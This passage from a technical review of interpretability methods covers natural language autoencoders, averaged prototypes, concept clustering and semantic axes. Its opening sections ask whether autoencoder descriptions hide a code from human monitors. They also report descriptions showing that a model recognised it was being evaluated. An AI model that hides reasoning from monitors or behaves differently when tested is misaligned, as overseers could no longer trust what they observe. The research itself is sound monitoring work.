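Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the verbalizer and the reconstructor had developed a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor mostly relies on their ordinary meaning. But the descriptions can still be false. If a verbalizer always named the same king for texts about a certain dynasty, the reconstructor would learn to treat the name as a sign of that dynasty, and the reconstruction error would fall even if none of the texts mentioned him.

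Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this objection in general form in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Reconstruction tests whether a description contains enough information to identify a vector, but a description can do that and still be wrong about what the vector does. Similarly, a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. Chalnev had already seen signs of this problem. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that his descriptions picked out the right vector from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but were worse than simple linear classifiers for classifying the same vectors.

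The tests on Qwen2.5-7B give the clearest evidence for this objection, because they changed only the summaries used in the warm start. In one experiment, every summary ended with a demand that Carthage be destroyed. The main training removed the sentence within 100 iterations, presumably because a constant sentence takes up space without helping to tell vectors apart. In another, Claude wrote deliberately false summaries. After training, the autoencoder that started from them had almost the same FVE as the normal one (0.68 compared with 0.70), although only 0.7% of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one.

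Part of the reason may be that most of the score comes from a small part of each description. Even the deliberately false summaries usually quoted the last few letters of the text correctly. When the researchers trained an autoencoder only on the final paragraph of normal summaries, which deals with the last token, the FVE still reached 0.67. The other paragraphs, which make claims about theme and context, apparently add very little to the score, so training does little to correct them.

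A finer test is to delete one claim at a time and measure the change in the error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims increased the error more on average than deleting false ones, and that deleting false claims related to the text increased it more than deleting unrelated false ones. The differences were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also evaluates claims individually, comparing the original reconstructor's score with that of an independent one. An independent reconstructor would not share conventions the original pair developed in training, but it might still associate a king with his dynasty.

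Lek and colleagues show that the reward can also overlook useful information. Suppose that h is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). Without a description, the best possible average error is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out half of the candidates, but the average of the remaining two is (0, 0), and the best average error is still 2. In general, for vectors of length 1, it is

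2 − 2|μ|

where μ is the average of all vectors compatible with the description. A more informative description that leaves μ unchanged earns nothing extra.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, adds noise to h and rewards the description for helping a second network remove it. If the noisy vector lies between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the description "horizontal" identifies the original as (1, 0). On Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA reduced the share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted from 77.8% to 60.8%, and the descriptions stayed about as useful. On the other two models, the rate remained above 70%. The new reward still doesn't measure whether a claim is true, and Lek and colleagues say it may favour unsupported wording too.

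### Fixed lists and free text

Retrieval from a fixed list of definitions can only return what the list contains, but a lexicographer wrote each entry to define some word. The wrong answers for *draw the curtains* were correct definitions of something else. A generator can invent an event, a quotation or a person, and its false sentences look the same as its true ones. Researchers can also check retrieval in a way that is harder with free text, by keeping the candidates fixed, swapping the vector for another and seeing whether the ranking changes, as Gong and colleagues do with candidate phrases.

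Free text is most useful when researchers don't know which candidates to list. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it began to answer in Russian. The researchers then found training examples with prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language. The J-lens might have listed *Russian*, but a single token could not have shown that the model represented Russian as the user's first language.

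Claims about what a model has concluded but not written are the hardest to check. In safety tests, some descriptions of Opus 4.6's vectors included the claim that the model was being evaluated. The source text can't confirm this, so the researchers varied the conditions. Such claims tended to become less common with more realistic prompts, and more common when the researchers added a vector associated with being tested. These results support the trend across many descriptions, but an individual description could still be made up.

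Generating free text also takes more compute than searching a stored list, which takes a fraction of a second. Training an autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every vector it explains, so it is impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The Concept Lens and the oracle lens, which check generated phrases against the vector, are a compromise between the two approaches.

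## Prototypes made by averaging examples

The vector of *bank* in a single sentence also reflects the rest of that sentence and the likely next word. Averaging the vectors from many sentences weakens these influences, because they vary between sentences and partly cancel, while what the vectors share remains. The average is a prototype of the word or sense.

### Building a prototype

1. Collect sentences that contain the word, if possible all in the same sense.
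2. Run the model on them and take the word's vector at a chosen layer. If the word consists of several tokens, average their vectors first.
3. Average over the n sentences: p = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n
4. Label p with the name of the sense, or with the examples whose vectors are most similar to it.

(SensePOLAR, a method for explaining vectors by pairs of opposites, uses averaged senses of this kind.)

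A word's senses should be averaged separately, because an average across senses can be closest to an unrelated word. Suppose two riverside occurrences of *bank* have the vectors (4, 1, 0) and (4, −1, 0), and two financial ones have (0, 1, 4) and (0, −1, 4). The prototypes of the two senses are (4, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 4). The average of all four vectors is (2, 0, 2), whose cosine with either prototype is only 0.71. If the reference set also contained *toll* at (1, 0, 1), its cosine with the average would be 1, even though none of the sentences were about tolls.

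When the two senses occur in unequal numbers, the rarer one disappears from the average instead. If nine out of ten occurrences are financial, the average is (0.4, 0, 3.6). Its cosine similarity is 0.99 with the financial prototype and 0.11 with the riverside one.

### One prototype per word

Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, averaged the vectors for all occurrences of a word without separating its senses. They wanted the resulting static vectors to stand in for a contextual model so that researchers could study it with older methods. They tested the vectors by comparing the cosines between them with human ratings of how similar or related the words are.

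The averages for the 24-layer version of BERT came from up to a million sentences for about 2,000 words. Their correlation with human ratings was 0.52 on SimLex-999, a set of 999 word pairs, compared with 0.44 for word2vec. They also beat word2vec and GloVe on the other three sets, even when the same layer was used for all the sets. Giving BERT each word without a sentence worked much less well.

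The best layers were mostly in the first quarter of the model, but they moved up as the number of sentences grew. On SimLex-999, the best layer was layer 1 with 100,000 sentences, layer 6 with 500,000 and layer 15 with a million. Vectors in later layers depend more on the sentence, so averaging out the differences takes more examples.

With 100,000 sentences, averages of GPT-2 vectors did worse than word2vec on three of the four sets, perhaps because a left-to-right model's vectors are partly about the next word.

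### Several prototypes per word

A bishop is like a rabbi because both are clergy, and like a rook because both are chess pieces. *When is a bishop not like a rook?* (Chronis and Erk, 2020) uses this example to argue that each comparison draws on different features of a word, which a single vector can't separate. The paper therefore gives each word several prototypes.

They took up to 100 sentences per word from the British National Corpus and grouped the word's BERT vectors with K-means. This algorithm starts with K provisional centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The final centres are the prototypes. The similarity of two words is that of their closest pair of prototypes:

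MaxSim(w, w′) = highest cosine between any prototype of w and any prototype of w′

The correlation with human ratings on SimLex-999 peaked at 0.608, with five prototypes at layer 8 (the 12 layers are numbered 0 to 11). To avoid choosing the number of prototypes (K) afterwards, Chronis and Erk also pooled the prototypes for every K from 1 to 9. This gave a correlation of 0.605 at layer 7, compared with 0.550 for the best single averages in the earlier study.

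For relatedness, as between *car* and *gasoline*, the last layer was best. On the largest relatedness set, extra prototypes made little difference in the first two layers, lowered the scores in the layers after that, and raised them from layer 8 upwards. Static vectors still scored slightly higher on two of the four relatedness sets, fastText on one and GloVe on the other. Using several prototypes thus seems to help mainly in the layers where context has the most influence and a single average loses the most.

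The clusters did not always correspond to senses. With K = 3, *river* had one cluster for the natural feature, one for names such as *River Doon*, and one for uses such as *river warden* and *river dolphin*. A dictionary would treat these as the same sense. The clusters for *stream* separated the natural feature from the blood stream and from phrases like "a stream of grain". When comparing the two words, MaxSim picked the two natural-feature clusters, as it should.

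Other useful prototypes were hard to label. People rated the similarity of *cat* and *lion* at 6.75 out of 10. The model's estimate was 5.79 with one prototype per word and 6.33 with seven. The chosen *lion* cluster contained mentions of surprisingly tame lions, while the *cat* cluster had no obvious interpretation. Part of the improvement came from leaving out clusters such as "the lion's share" and pubs called the Red Lion, which would have pulled a single average away from the animal sense.

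### Choosing the number of prototypes

*Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement* (2026) sets the number of k-means clusters to 3 for *run* and gets clusters that roughly match running a program, running for exercise and running for office. K-means returns the number of clusters the user specifies, so it would also have divided a word with only one sense into three.

Using too many prototypes causes a different kind of error. Chronis and Erk found that 50 prototypes per word worked worse than ten or fewer. With 50, some prototypes represent just one unusual sentence, so any two words are likely to have a pair of prototypes that are close by chance.

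Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (2026), in *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, tested methods that choose the number of clusters for each word automatically. Earlier test sets contained mostly ambiguous words. Theirs keeps the natural frequencies of words and senses, including many words that occur in only one sense. The score, B-cubed F1, combines two averages over all occurrences of a word:

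precision = share of an occurrence's cluster that has the same sense

recall = share of the occurrences with that sense that are in its cluster

Putting all occurrences of a word into one cluster scored 73.6 out of 100, and no method that worked without a dictionary did better. Clustering BERT's vectors scored 71.1. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 66.9 when asked to group the sentences, though newer models may do better. Some methods had a small lead over the single cluster only for verbs, which have the most senses.

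The score partly explains this result. Suppose a word occurs nine times in one sense and once in another. Putting all ten occurrences in one cluster gives a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.90. If a method isolates the rare sense correctly but splits the common one into groups of five and four, precision rises to 1 but recall falls to 0.56, and F1 is only 0.71. For explaining vectors, the second clustering could be more useful, because a reader can merge two prototypes with the same meaning but can't recover a sense that has no prototype. The study is still a reason not to give every word several prototypes and present each as a sense.

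Mosolova and colleagues raised the score from 71.1 to 73.6 by adding up to 150 unlabelled sentences per word before clustering. Taking the number of clusters from Wiktionary, a free online dictionary, worked better than estimating it from the vectors. On separate test words, their best system, which also used Wiktionary's example sentences, scored 76.0, compared with 74.4 for the single cluster.

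A rare sense also needs enough occurrences to form a cluster. *Decoder-based Sense Knowledge Distillation* (2026) builds its prototypes from up to 2,000 occurrences of each token in a left-to-right model. A sense that accounts for 1% of a word's uses would appear about 20 times in a sample of 2,000, but about once in the 100 sentences that Chronis and Erk used.

### Keeping the labelled examples

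With sense labels, one can skip the averaging and use every example as an anchor. Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues (2019), in *Does BERT Make Any Sense?*, did this for word sense disambiguation, the task of choosing the right sense from a dictionary's list. For each occurrence, they searched the labelled examples of the same word and took the sense of the nearest one by cosine similarity. The scores are F1 percentages on two standard tests:

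| Method | SensEval-2 | SensEval-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most frequent sense | 54.8 | 59.0 |
| Flair embeddings | 65.3 | 68.8 |
| ELMo embeddings | 67.6 | 70.7 |
| BERT embeddings | 76.1 | 78.6 |

BERT's scores were the best published at the time. In a two-dimensional plot of six senses of *bank*, some senses formed clearly separate clusters with BERT, while with Flair most were scattered across the whole plot.

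Taking a vote among several neighbours can reduce the effect of a single bad match, but it favours common senses. If a word has 40 examples of one sense and three of another, the rare sense can never win a vote among ten neighbours when the other seven all have the common sense. Wiedemann and colleagues therefore limited the number of voters to

k′ = min(k, number of examples of the word's rarest sense)

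which is 3 in this case. Voting improved the scores by at most 1.5 points on these tests.

The method did less well when the labelled examples came from other kinds of text and often included only one or two sentences per sense. On a test with fine distinctions between senses, it scored 59.8, while a neural network trained on BERT's vectors had reached 71.4. That network had more training data, but the gap suggests that the vectors contain information about senses that a neighbour search misses.

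Every prediction comes from a particular sentence, so readers can look up the cause of an error. For a sentence about guns along a river bank, the nearest example was about a marine behind a grass bank who throws a grenade. Both sentences are military, which apparently outweighed the difference between a river's edge and a ridge of earth. In another error, both sentences were about a property company's "land bank", but the nearest example was labelled "financial institution", probably by mistake. A prototype would have been less sensitive to either example, but it would also have hidden the reason for the error.

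### Clusters of different words

The methods described so far build prototypes for one word at a time. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) clustered the vectors of many words together, without deciding in advance what the clusters should represent. They applied hierarchical clustering to the vectors of about 210,000 word occurrences from news sentences. This method starts with each vector in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger least increases the variance within clusters. They stopped at 1,000 clusters per layer.

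Three annotators then read the words in 279 clusters from the last layer, along with the sentences they appeared in, and gave each cluster a label if they could. They found 243 clusters (87%) meaningful. One cluster contained decimals used as percentages, and a neighbouring one contained decimals used for sums of money. Another combined *Moms*, *Granny* and *Aunt* with *Maid*, *Nanny* and *housekeeper*, which suggests that BERT associates these jobs with women.

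Far fewer clusters matched existing linguistic categories. Dalvi and colleagues counted a match if at least 90% of a cluster's words belonged to one category. Of the 1,000 clusters, 30% matched a part of speech (50% with broader parts of speech) and 23% matched a pattern of capital letters. These results are compatible with the 87%, because a group like German place names is meaningful without being a grammatical category. But "meaningful" is also a generous standard, since a group of words that only share their first letters qualifies.

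Hierarchical clustering needs a similarity for every pair of vectors, which took about 400 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 vectors. Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, compared it with K-means, using 600 clusters and a stricter threshold of 95%. On the last layer of a BERT model trained to label parts of speech, 48% of the hierarchical clusters and 60% of the K-means clusters matched a part of speech. K-means could also process all 906,000 occurrences in 14 gigabytes, which raised the share of its clusters that matched to 68%. These percentages are high partly because the model was trained on the same categories.

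In Llama-2-7B, which had no such training, 27.5% of the clusters at layer 20 matched, and together they covered 56% of the parts of speech. Leaving out words that occurred fewer than five times or more than 1,000 times reduced coverage to 29%. Such filters save memory but remove anchors that the explanation may need.

### Clusters in newer models

K-means and hierarchical clustering assign every token to some cluster. Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, instead looked for regions where vectors are dense and left the remaining tokens unassigned. They applied this method to nine models, including Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen3, with 100,000 tokens per layer. The median share of tokens assigned to a cluster was 45%, falling from about 65% in early layers to 40% in later ones. A cluster needed at least 50 tokens, so some unassigned tokens may belong to rare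 but genuine groups. Even so, a method that assigns every token to a concept probably gives many tokens a concept that fits them poorly.

A language model judged 53% of the clusters in Qwen3-8B to be syntactic and 40% semantic, and judged the two kinds to be about equally common in Llama. Not all clusters are syntactic or semantic. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) reports clusters that are often by-products of how the tokenizer splits words.

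Whether a model uses its clusters is a separate question, which Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, tested by removing them. Their method, VQLC, learns a fixed set of code vectors together with a small network that maps the model's vectors to them, and then averages the mapped vectors assigned to each code. To test such an average, they scale it to length 1, call it v, and remove its direction from the vector h behind a prediction:

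h′ = h − (h · v)v

The researchers then measure how much the model's confidence in its answer changes. In Llama-2, on the task of recognising toxic comments, the change was 0.123 for VQLC, 0.080 for hierarchical clustering and 0.050 for K-means. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that they had trained on the task, K-means did slightly better than VQLC.

The concepts rated best did not always have the largest effect on the model's confidence. For news classification in Llama-2, language-model judges ranked the K-means concepts clearly first, yet removing them changed the confidence least, by 0.010 compared with 0.028 for VQLC. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that the prediction depends on the prototype.

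### Variation within a sense

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, asked whether models give each word a limited number of sense vectors or a different vector for every context. Prototypes work best if each word has a limited number of sense vectors, because averaging vectors that change with every context discards differences that may matter.

Some of these differences are systematic. *Skilled* describes a different ability in a surgeon than in a carpenter, while *French* means the same thing for both. Goodale and Mascarenhas, in *Systematic polysemy in adjective-noun combination in contextual word embeddings*, found evidence that the adjective vectors of BERT and similar models reflect this difference. Averaging the vectors for all uses of *skilled* would lose the kind of skill, just as averaging the riverside vectors in the toy example turned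 second coordinates of 1 and −1 into 0.

Averaging may lose more information for abstract words. Chronis and Erk found that in BERT's upper layers, the occurrences within a cluster tend to be further apart for abstract words than for concrete ones, although the correlation was weak (at most 0.26 in absolute value).

An average also doesn't capture the shape of a cluster. If the vectors form a crescent, their average can lie outside it, closer to some unrelated vector than to any of the cluster's own examples. When Dalvi and colleagues tried assigning new words to the cluster with the nearest average, the assignments were inaccurate because the clusters had irregular shapes. They trained a classifier instead, which reached a precision of 75% on held-out data. For an irregularly shaped cluster, a few real occurrences from different parts of it make better anchors than its average.

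## Explaining a direction by what lies at its two ends

An average of several vectors can also mark one end of a scale. To build a scale for size, we can average the vectors of *large*, *big* and *huge*, average those of *small*, *little* and *tiny*, and subtract one average from the other:

v = average of the positive pole − average of the negative pole

Dividing v by its length gives a direction, and projecting any other vector onto that direction gives that vector's position on the scale. A direction built this way is called a semantic axis, and the words that define its poles are called its seed words.

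One pole alone would be a poor guide to the direction. The vector of *big* reflects the word's size meaning, but also other properties, such as being a common adjective that people use about many kinds of objects. *Small* shares most of these other properties, so they cancel in the subtraction, like the first coordinate in the toy example with *river* and *money*.

### Scales for words

Dolphins and alligators are similar in size but differ in how dangerous they are, and a single cosine between their vectors can't represent both facts. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, therefore compared words along one axis at a time. They built an axis for each of 17 properties by choosing three seed words for each pole and averaging the nine differences between GloVe vectors from opposite poles. This gives the same v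 as the formula above. Each of their 52 experiments paired a category with a property, such as animals with size, and 25 people rated the items.

The median correlation between projections and ratings was 0.47, with a range from −0.15 for cities by cost to 0.94 for first names by gender. The raters mostly agreed with each other, and adjusting for noise in their ratings raised the median only to 0.52. When Grand and colleagues projected the words onto a single pole instead of the difference between the two, the median fell to 0.06.

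The axes order less obvious cases to some extent, not just extremes such as whales and mice. In the 32 experiments with statistically significant results, removing the ten most extreme items lowered the median correlation from 0.61 to 0.47. Over all 52 experiments, BERT did slightly worse than GloVe, with a median correlation of 0.42, and ELMo did much worse, with 0.26.

*SemAxis* (An, Kwak and Ahn, 2018) had earlier built 732 axes from pairs of opposites in ConceptNet, a database of relations between concepts, and used crowdworkers to confirm that the pairs were opposites. It scored each word by its cosine with v instead of its projection, so that a word would not land at an end of the scale just because its vector was long. The main purpose was to compare how communities use words. *Soft*, for instance, may be more negative in discussions of sport than in discussions of toy animals, and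 an axis from *bad* to *good* can show this if researchers train separate word vectors on each.

### POLAR

Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues (2020), in *The POLAR Framework*, use many axes at once. They took the idea from the semantic differential, a questionnaire from the 1950s in which people rate a word like *love* on scales such as rivalry to friendship. POLAR replaces the 300 unnamed coordinates of a word2vec or GloVe vector with one coordinate for each of up to 1,468 pairs of opposites:

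1. For each pair i, subtract one word's vector from the other's to get a difference vector aᵢ.
2. Stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix A.
3. Look for numbers p₁, p₂, … such that the word's vector x is the weighted sum p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … In matrix form, this is Aᵀp = x.
4. Solve for p with the pseudo-inverse, p = (Aᵀ)⁺x.

An ordinary inverse exists only for some square matrices. With fewer axes than original coordinates, there is usually no exact solution, and the pseudo-inverse gives the weighted sum closest to x. With more axes, there are infinitely many solutions, and the pseudo-inverse gives the one with the shortest p.

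Plain projection would multiply instead of solving. If each row of A has length 1, the projections are s = Ax. When the axes are fewer than the coordinates and none is a combination of the others, the two are related by

p = (AAᵀ)⁻¹ s

The entries of AAᵀ are the dot products between the axes. If all axes are at right angles, AAᵀ is the identity matrix and p equals s. If they overlap, the inverse corrects for the overlap, and p can be very different from s.

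Suppose the axis from *small* to *large* is (1, 0) and the axis from *weak* to *strong* is (0.8, 0.6), which points in a similar direction:

| Word vector | Projection: large | Projection: strong | POLAR: large | POLAR: strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 1.6 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.4 | −0.33 | 1.67 |

The first word is both large and strong by projection, but its strength coordinate in POLAR is zero because the size axis already accounts for the whole vector. The second word is on the large side by projection but slightly on the small side in POLAR. A POLAR coordinate is thus the amount of an axis in a word's vector after accounting for the other axes, much like a coefficient in a multiple regression.

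A word's score on one axis therefore depends on which other axes are in the set. If we add a second axis from *little* to *big* that also equals (1, 0), the first word's score of 2 splits into 1 on each axis. A property that many pairs cover could rank lower for a word because its score is divided among them, while a property with only one pair keeps its full score.

The calculation also becomes unstable when the number of axes is close to the number of original coordinates. Some combinations of axes then nearly cancel, so tiny changes in x cause huge changes in p. Mathew and colleagues therefore left out results obtained with around 300 axes.

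To show that the new coordinates keep the information in the old ones, *The POLAR Framework* compares the two as inputs for tasks such as classifying news articles and questions. Their accuracies were mostly within a few per cent of each other. For question classification with word2vec, accuracy was 95.8% with POLAR and 95.4% without. These results are only weak evidence that antonyms are a good choice of axes. If the 1,468 axes span the whole 300-dimensional space, as they almost certainly do, then Aᵀp returns the original vector exactly, and 1,468 random directions would lose nothing either.

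A survey tested the labels more directly. For each of 100 words, three annotators picked the five antonym pairs that best described it from ten shown in random order: the five with the largest POLAR scores, positive or negative, and five drawn at random from the bottom half of the ranking. The pair that most annotators chose was one of POLAR's top five for 87.6% of words, against 50% by chance. The two most popular pairs were both among those five for 66.7% of words, against 22% by chance, and all five most popular pairs were for only 8.6%. The annotators agreed on only 2.4 pairs on average. Because the alternatives came from the bottom half, the test shows that POLAR's top pairs are better than low-ranked ones, but not that they are the best of the 1,468.

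For the word2vec vector of *phone*, the top pairs included *mobile* and *stationary*, which is helpful, but also *fix* and *science*, which are not really opposites. For *apple*, they included *company* and *loneliness*. That pair is about companionship and fits *apple* only by accident, presumably because the vector of *company* reflects businesses, one of which is Apple.

### Senses as poles

*SensePOLAR* (Engler, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023) avoids such accidents by using word senses as poles. WordNet, a dictionary database, lists opposites for individual senses, so *right* has one opposite for directions and another for correctness. The researchers kept the 1,763 pairs with example sentences for both senses, made a prototype of each sense from BERT's vectors, and subtracted one prototype from the other to get an axis for each pair. The remaining steps are the same as in POLAR, except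 that the researchers also subtracted the average word vector at the end, which partly corrects for anisotropy.

They considered a plain linear transformation, presumably multiplication by A, instead of the change of basis, but found that it did not preserve the separation between senses.

SensePOLAR uses word senses as poles, so *black* and *white* give two axes, one for colour and one for ethnicity. Words like *milk* and *coal* are clearly apart on the colour axis and near the middle of the ethnicity axis. The survey of SensePOLAR was like POLAR's, but used only 15 common words in short contexts. The annotators' first choice of axis was among SensePOLAR's top five in 87.6% of cases, the same as in POLAR's survey, and both of their first two choices were among them in 55.8%.

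A second survey is more relevant to contextual embeddings. Participants saw the top ten axes for one occurrence of an ambiguous word, with the word's score on each, and chose which of two senses it had. They chose correctly about 95% of the time, though Engler and colleagues had picked the examples by hand. The top axes for *left* differed depending on whether it meant the direction or going away, which a static vector could not have shown.

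Some scores are implausible as descriptions. For example, *doctor* was far towards *guilty* on the axis from *innocent* to *guilty*. Engler and colleagues suggest that texts about guilty doctors are more common than texts about innocent ones, because innocent doctors don't make interesting stories. If so, the axis correctly reflects which words appear together, and it would be a mistake to read the score as the model's description of doctors.

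### Axes for describing people

Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman (2022) ran into the same problem in *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes*, for which they built 723 axes to describe how texts refer to people. Health occupations scored high for *unhealthy*, *pathologic* and *asthmatic*, although these adjectives describe the patients. If mentions of women are close to *unpleasant*, the text may be about unpleasant things that happen to women, or its writers may find women unpleasant. The score isn't enough to tell which, so somebody has to read the sentences with the most extreme scores.

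Opposites are also hard to separate because they fit into the same sentences. "The soup was hot" and "the soup was cold" give BERT almost the same context. Lucy and colleagues therefore hid the adjective in each sentence and had BERT estimate how probable its synonyms and antonyms were in the gap. They discarded sentences where the antonyms were more probable on average, and from the rest kept the 100 in which the synonyms were most probable.

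To check an axis, they left out one adjective, rebuilt the axis from the others, and computed the cosine between the two. The adjective should be on the side of its own pole. An axis counted as consistent if this was true on average for both poles:

| Method | Average score | Consistent axes |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.101 | 503 |
| BERT, random sentences | 0.084 | 393 |
| BERT, selected sentences | 0.101 | 436 |
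| BERT, random sentences, standardised | 0.111 | 468 |
| BERT, selected sentences, standardised | 0.133 | 512 |

Standardising, which means subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation, helped at least as much as selecting sentences did. Even the best method left more than 200 axes inconsistent, and BERT did particularly badly on directions such as left and right, and on *lower-class* and *upper-class*. So a pair of opposite words does not guarantee that the model has a usable scale between them.

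Three students ranked the methods by how well each method's top poles described 11 groups of occupations. The best method in the table also got the best average rank from the students, 1.97 out of five, while GloVe's was 3.49.

An axis for contextual embeddings can score a single mention of a word. Lucy and colleagues applied theirs to mentions of women in 14 years of posts from online communities hostile to women. The word itself strongly influenced the score, so they replaced each word for a woman with *person* or *people* to measure only the context. By this measure, the contexts were closer to *detestable* and *dirty* than those in ordinary forums about relationships, especially from late 2017 to mid-2019. Without the replacement, a change in vocabulary could have looked like a change in what people wrote about women.

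### What else the subtraction measures

With single adjectives, the two poles are usually the same kind of word. With phrases this is harder to arrange. *Medical practitioner* is more complex than *doctor*, but it is also longer, rarer, and made of an adjective and a noun. Subtracting the vectors gives

difference = complexity + length + frequency + syntax + everything else

and nothing in the calculation separates the terms. A text could score high on this axis because it contains adjectives or rare words.

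Averaging several matched pairs reduces unwanted differences between the two ends, such as length. *Medical practitioner* is more complex than *doctor* and longer, while *hypertension* is more complex than *high blood pressure* but shorter. If we average the two differences, complexity stays and length mostly cancels. Unwanted differences that vary at random from pair to pair shrink in proportion to 1/√n when averaged over n pairs, so seven pairs reduce them to about 38% of their typical size in a single pair. A difference that goes the same way in every pair doesn't shrink.

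Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2023), in *Representation of Lexical Stylistic Features in Language Models' Embedding Space*, built axes for complexity, formality and figurative language from seven pairs each, including the two above. The complexity pairs are well balanced for word count, with the complex phrase longer in two, shorter in two and equally long in three. The formal phrase is shorter in five of the formality pairs, such as *father* for *my dad* or *decade* for *ten years*, and never longer. The formality axis may therefore partly reflect the absence of small words like *my* and *a*.

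Frequency is harder to balance because complex words really are rarer. Lyu and colleagues tested the axes on pairs of texts with similar meaning, where the task was to pick the more complex, formal or figurative one. As a baseline they simply picked the text with the rarer words. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and guessing gives about 50. For BERT and its relatives, they come from the model and layer that did best on separate validation data:

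| Test | Frequency | GloVe axis | Contextual axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity, words and phrases | 83.2 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
| Complexity, sentences | 51.0 | 60.0 | 76.5 |
| Formality, words and phrases | 61.0 | 76.8 | 68.7 |
| Formality, sentences | 41.4 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| Figurative language, sentences | 49.7 | 54.3 | 72.9 |

For short texts, the complexity axis is barely better than counting word frequencies, so on this evidence it could be mostly a frequency scale. The results for sentences are more convincing, because frequency is useless there and the contextual axis still finds the more complex sentence in three quarters of cases. (Correcting for anisotropy raised the 86.2 to 90.4, but lowered the score for complex sentences.)

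One pair can be enough if it is very well matched. In earlier work that Lyu and colleagues build on, Garí Soler and Apidianaki ranked adjectives by intensity using differences such as *horrible* minus *bad*, and a single pair did almost as well as a whole collection. *Horrible* and *bad* are both single adjectives with similar meanings, so they differ in little besides intensity.

### Dependence on the seed words

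Even ordinary adjectives can give very different axes for the same property. An and colleagues built 100 sentiment axes by pairing each of ten positive words with each of ten negative ones. They measured performance by AUC, the percentage of cases in which a randomly chosen positive word scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. *Good* and *bad* gave 92.4, *happy* and *evil* gave 67.2, and the average was 78.2. *Happy* and *evil* differ in more than sentiment, since one is mainly about feelings and the other about morals.

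Adding the ten nearest neighbours of each seed word raised the average to 80.6 and the worst result to just over 71. However, neighbours can have the wrong meaning. Lucy and colleagues mention an axis from *green*, meaning inexperienced, to *experienced*. The neighbours of *green* include *red*, so adding them turns that pole into a set of colours. Neighbours can also be antonyms, which would move the two poles closer together. Lucy and colleagues took synonyms from WordNet instead, but WordNet has problems too, such as listing *fat* as similar to *gross*.

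Researchers often use axes to measure prejudice in a collection of texts, but a poor choice of seed words can build prejudice into the measurement. *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) collected 178 sets of seed words from 18 well-known papers. One set for domestic work contained *mom* and *mum*, and one for ugliness contained *fat*, *chubby* and *wrinkled*. Seven of the papers reused seeds from earlier work, but a reused word may be rare or have a different meaning in the new texts.

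The choice of words also changed the results. Antoniak and Mimno took six published sets of words for women and measured their cosine with an average vector for unpleasantness. The results were similar across the six sets in word vectors trained on reviews of romance novels, but varied widely in vectors trained on reviews of history books and biographies. Someone comparing the two genres with only one set could reach a conclusion that another set would not support.

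They also measured how far apart an axis places its own seeds. All words in the vocabulary are ranked along the axis, and

coherence = |average rank of one seed set − average rank of the other|

rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. One pair of sets for female and male, with words such as *sister*, *mother* and *brother*, *father*, scored 0.909. Another, with *countrywoman*, *sororal* and *witches* against *countryman*, *fraternal* and *wizards*, scored 0.375. Two sets of surnames meant to represent Black and white Americans scored 0.050, which is not surprising, since both contained *Harris* and *Robinson*. A low score is a good reason to reject an axis. A high score is less informative, because *mile* and *yards* against *example* and *instance* scored 1.000 without forming any meaningful scale.

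### Adjusting an axis with human ratings

If people have already rated some words, the ratings can help to correct a poor choice of seeds. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, look for a vector f that minimises

α × sum of (w · f − c y − b)² + (1 − α) × (1 − cosine(f, v))

where the sum runs over words with vector w and rating y, and c and b adjust the scale. The first part matches the ratings, and the second keeps f close to the seed axis v. The best version also treats the seed words as if people had given them ratings beyond the most extreme real ones. On the data from Grand and colleagues, these were the percentages of word pairs in the right order:

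| Vectors | Seeds only | Ratings only | Seeds and ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 64 | 54 | 80 |
| BERT | 64 | 51 | 71 |
| RoBERTa | 57 | 51 | 69 |

Ranking the words by frequency gave 58%. Ratings alone failed because a category has at most 50 words and a GloVe vector has 300 coordinates, so countless directions match the ratings of the training words perfectly. When Erk and Apidianaki made the ratings meaningless by shuffling them among the words, they still found a perfect fit every time.

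The percentages probably overstate the improvement. Each test used a fifth of the words, and about 90% of the pairs it counted consisted of a test word and a training word. A method that reproduced the training ratings exactly and gave every test word the average rating would order about three quarters of those pairs correctly without any information about the test words, an advantage the seed axis does not have.

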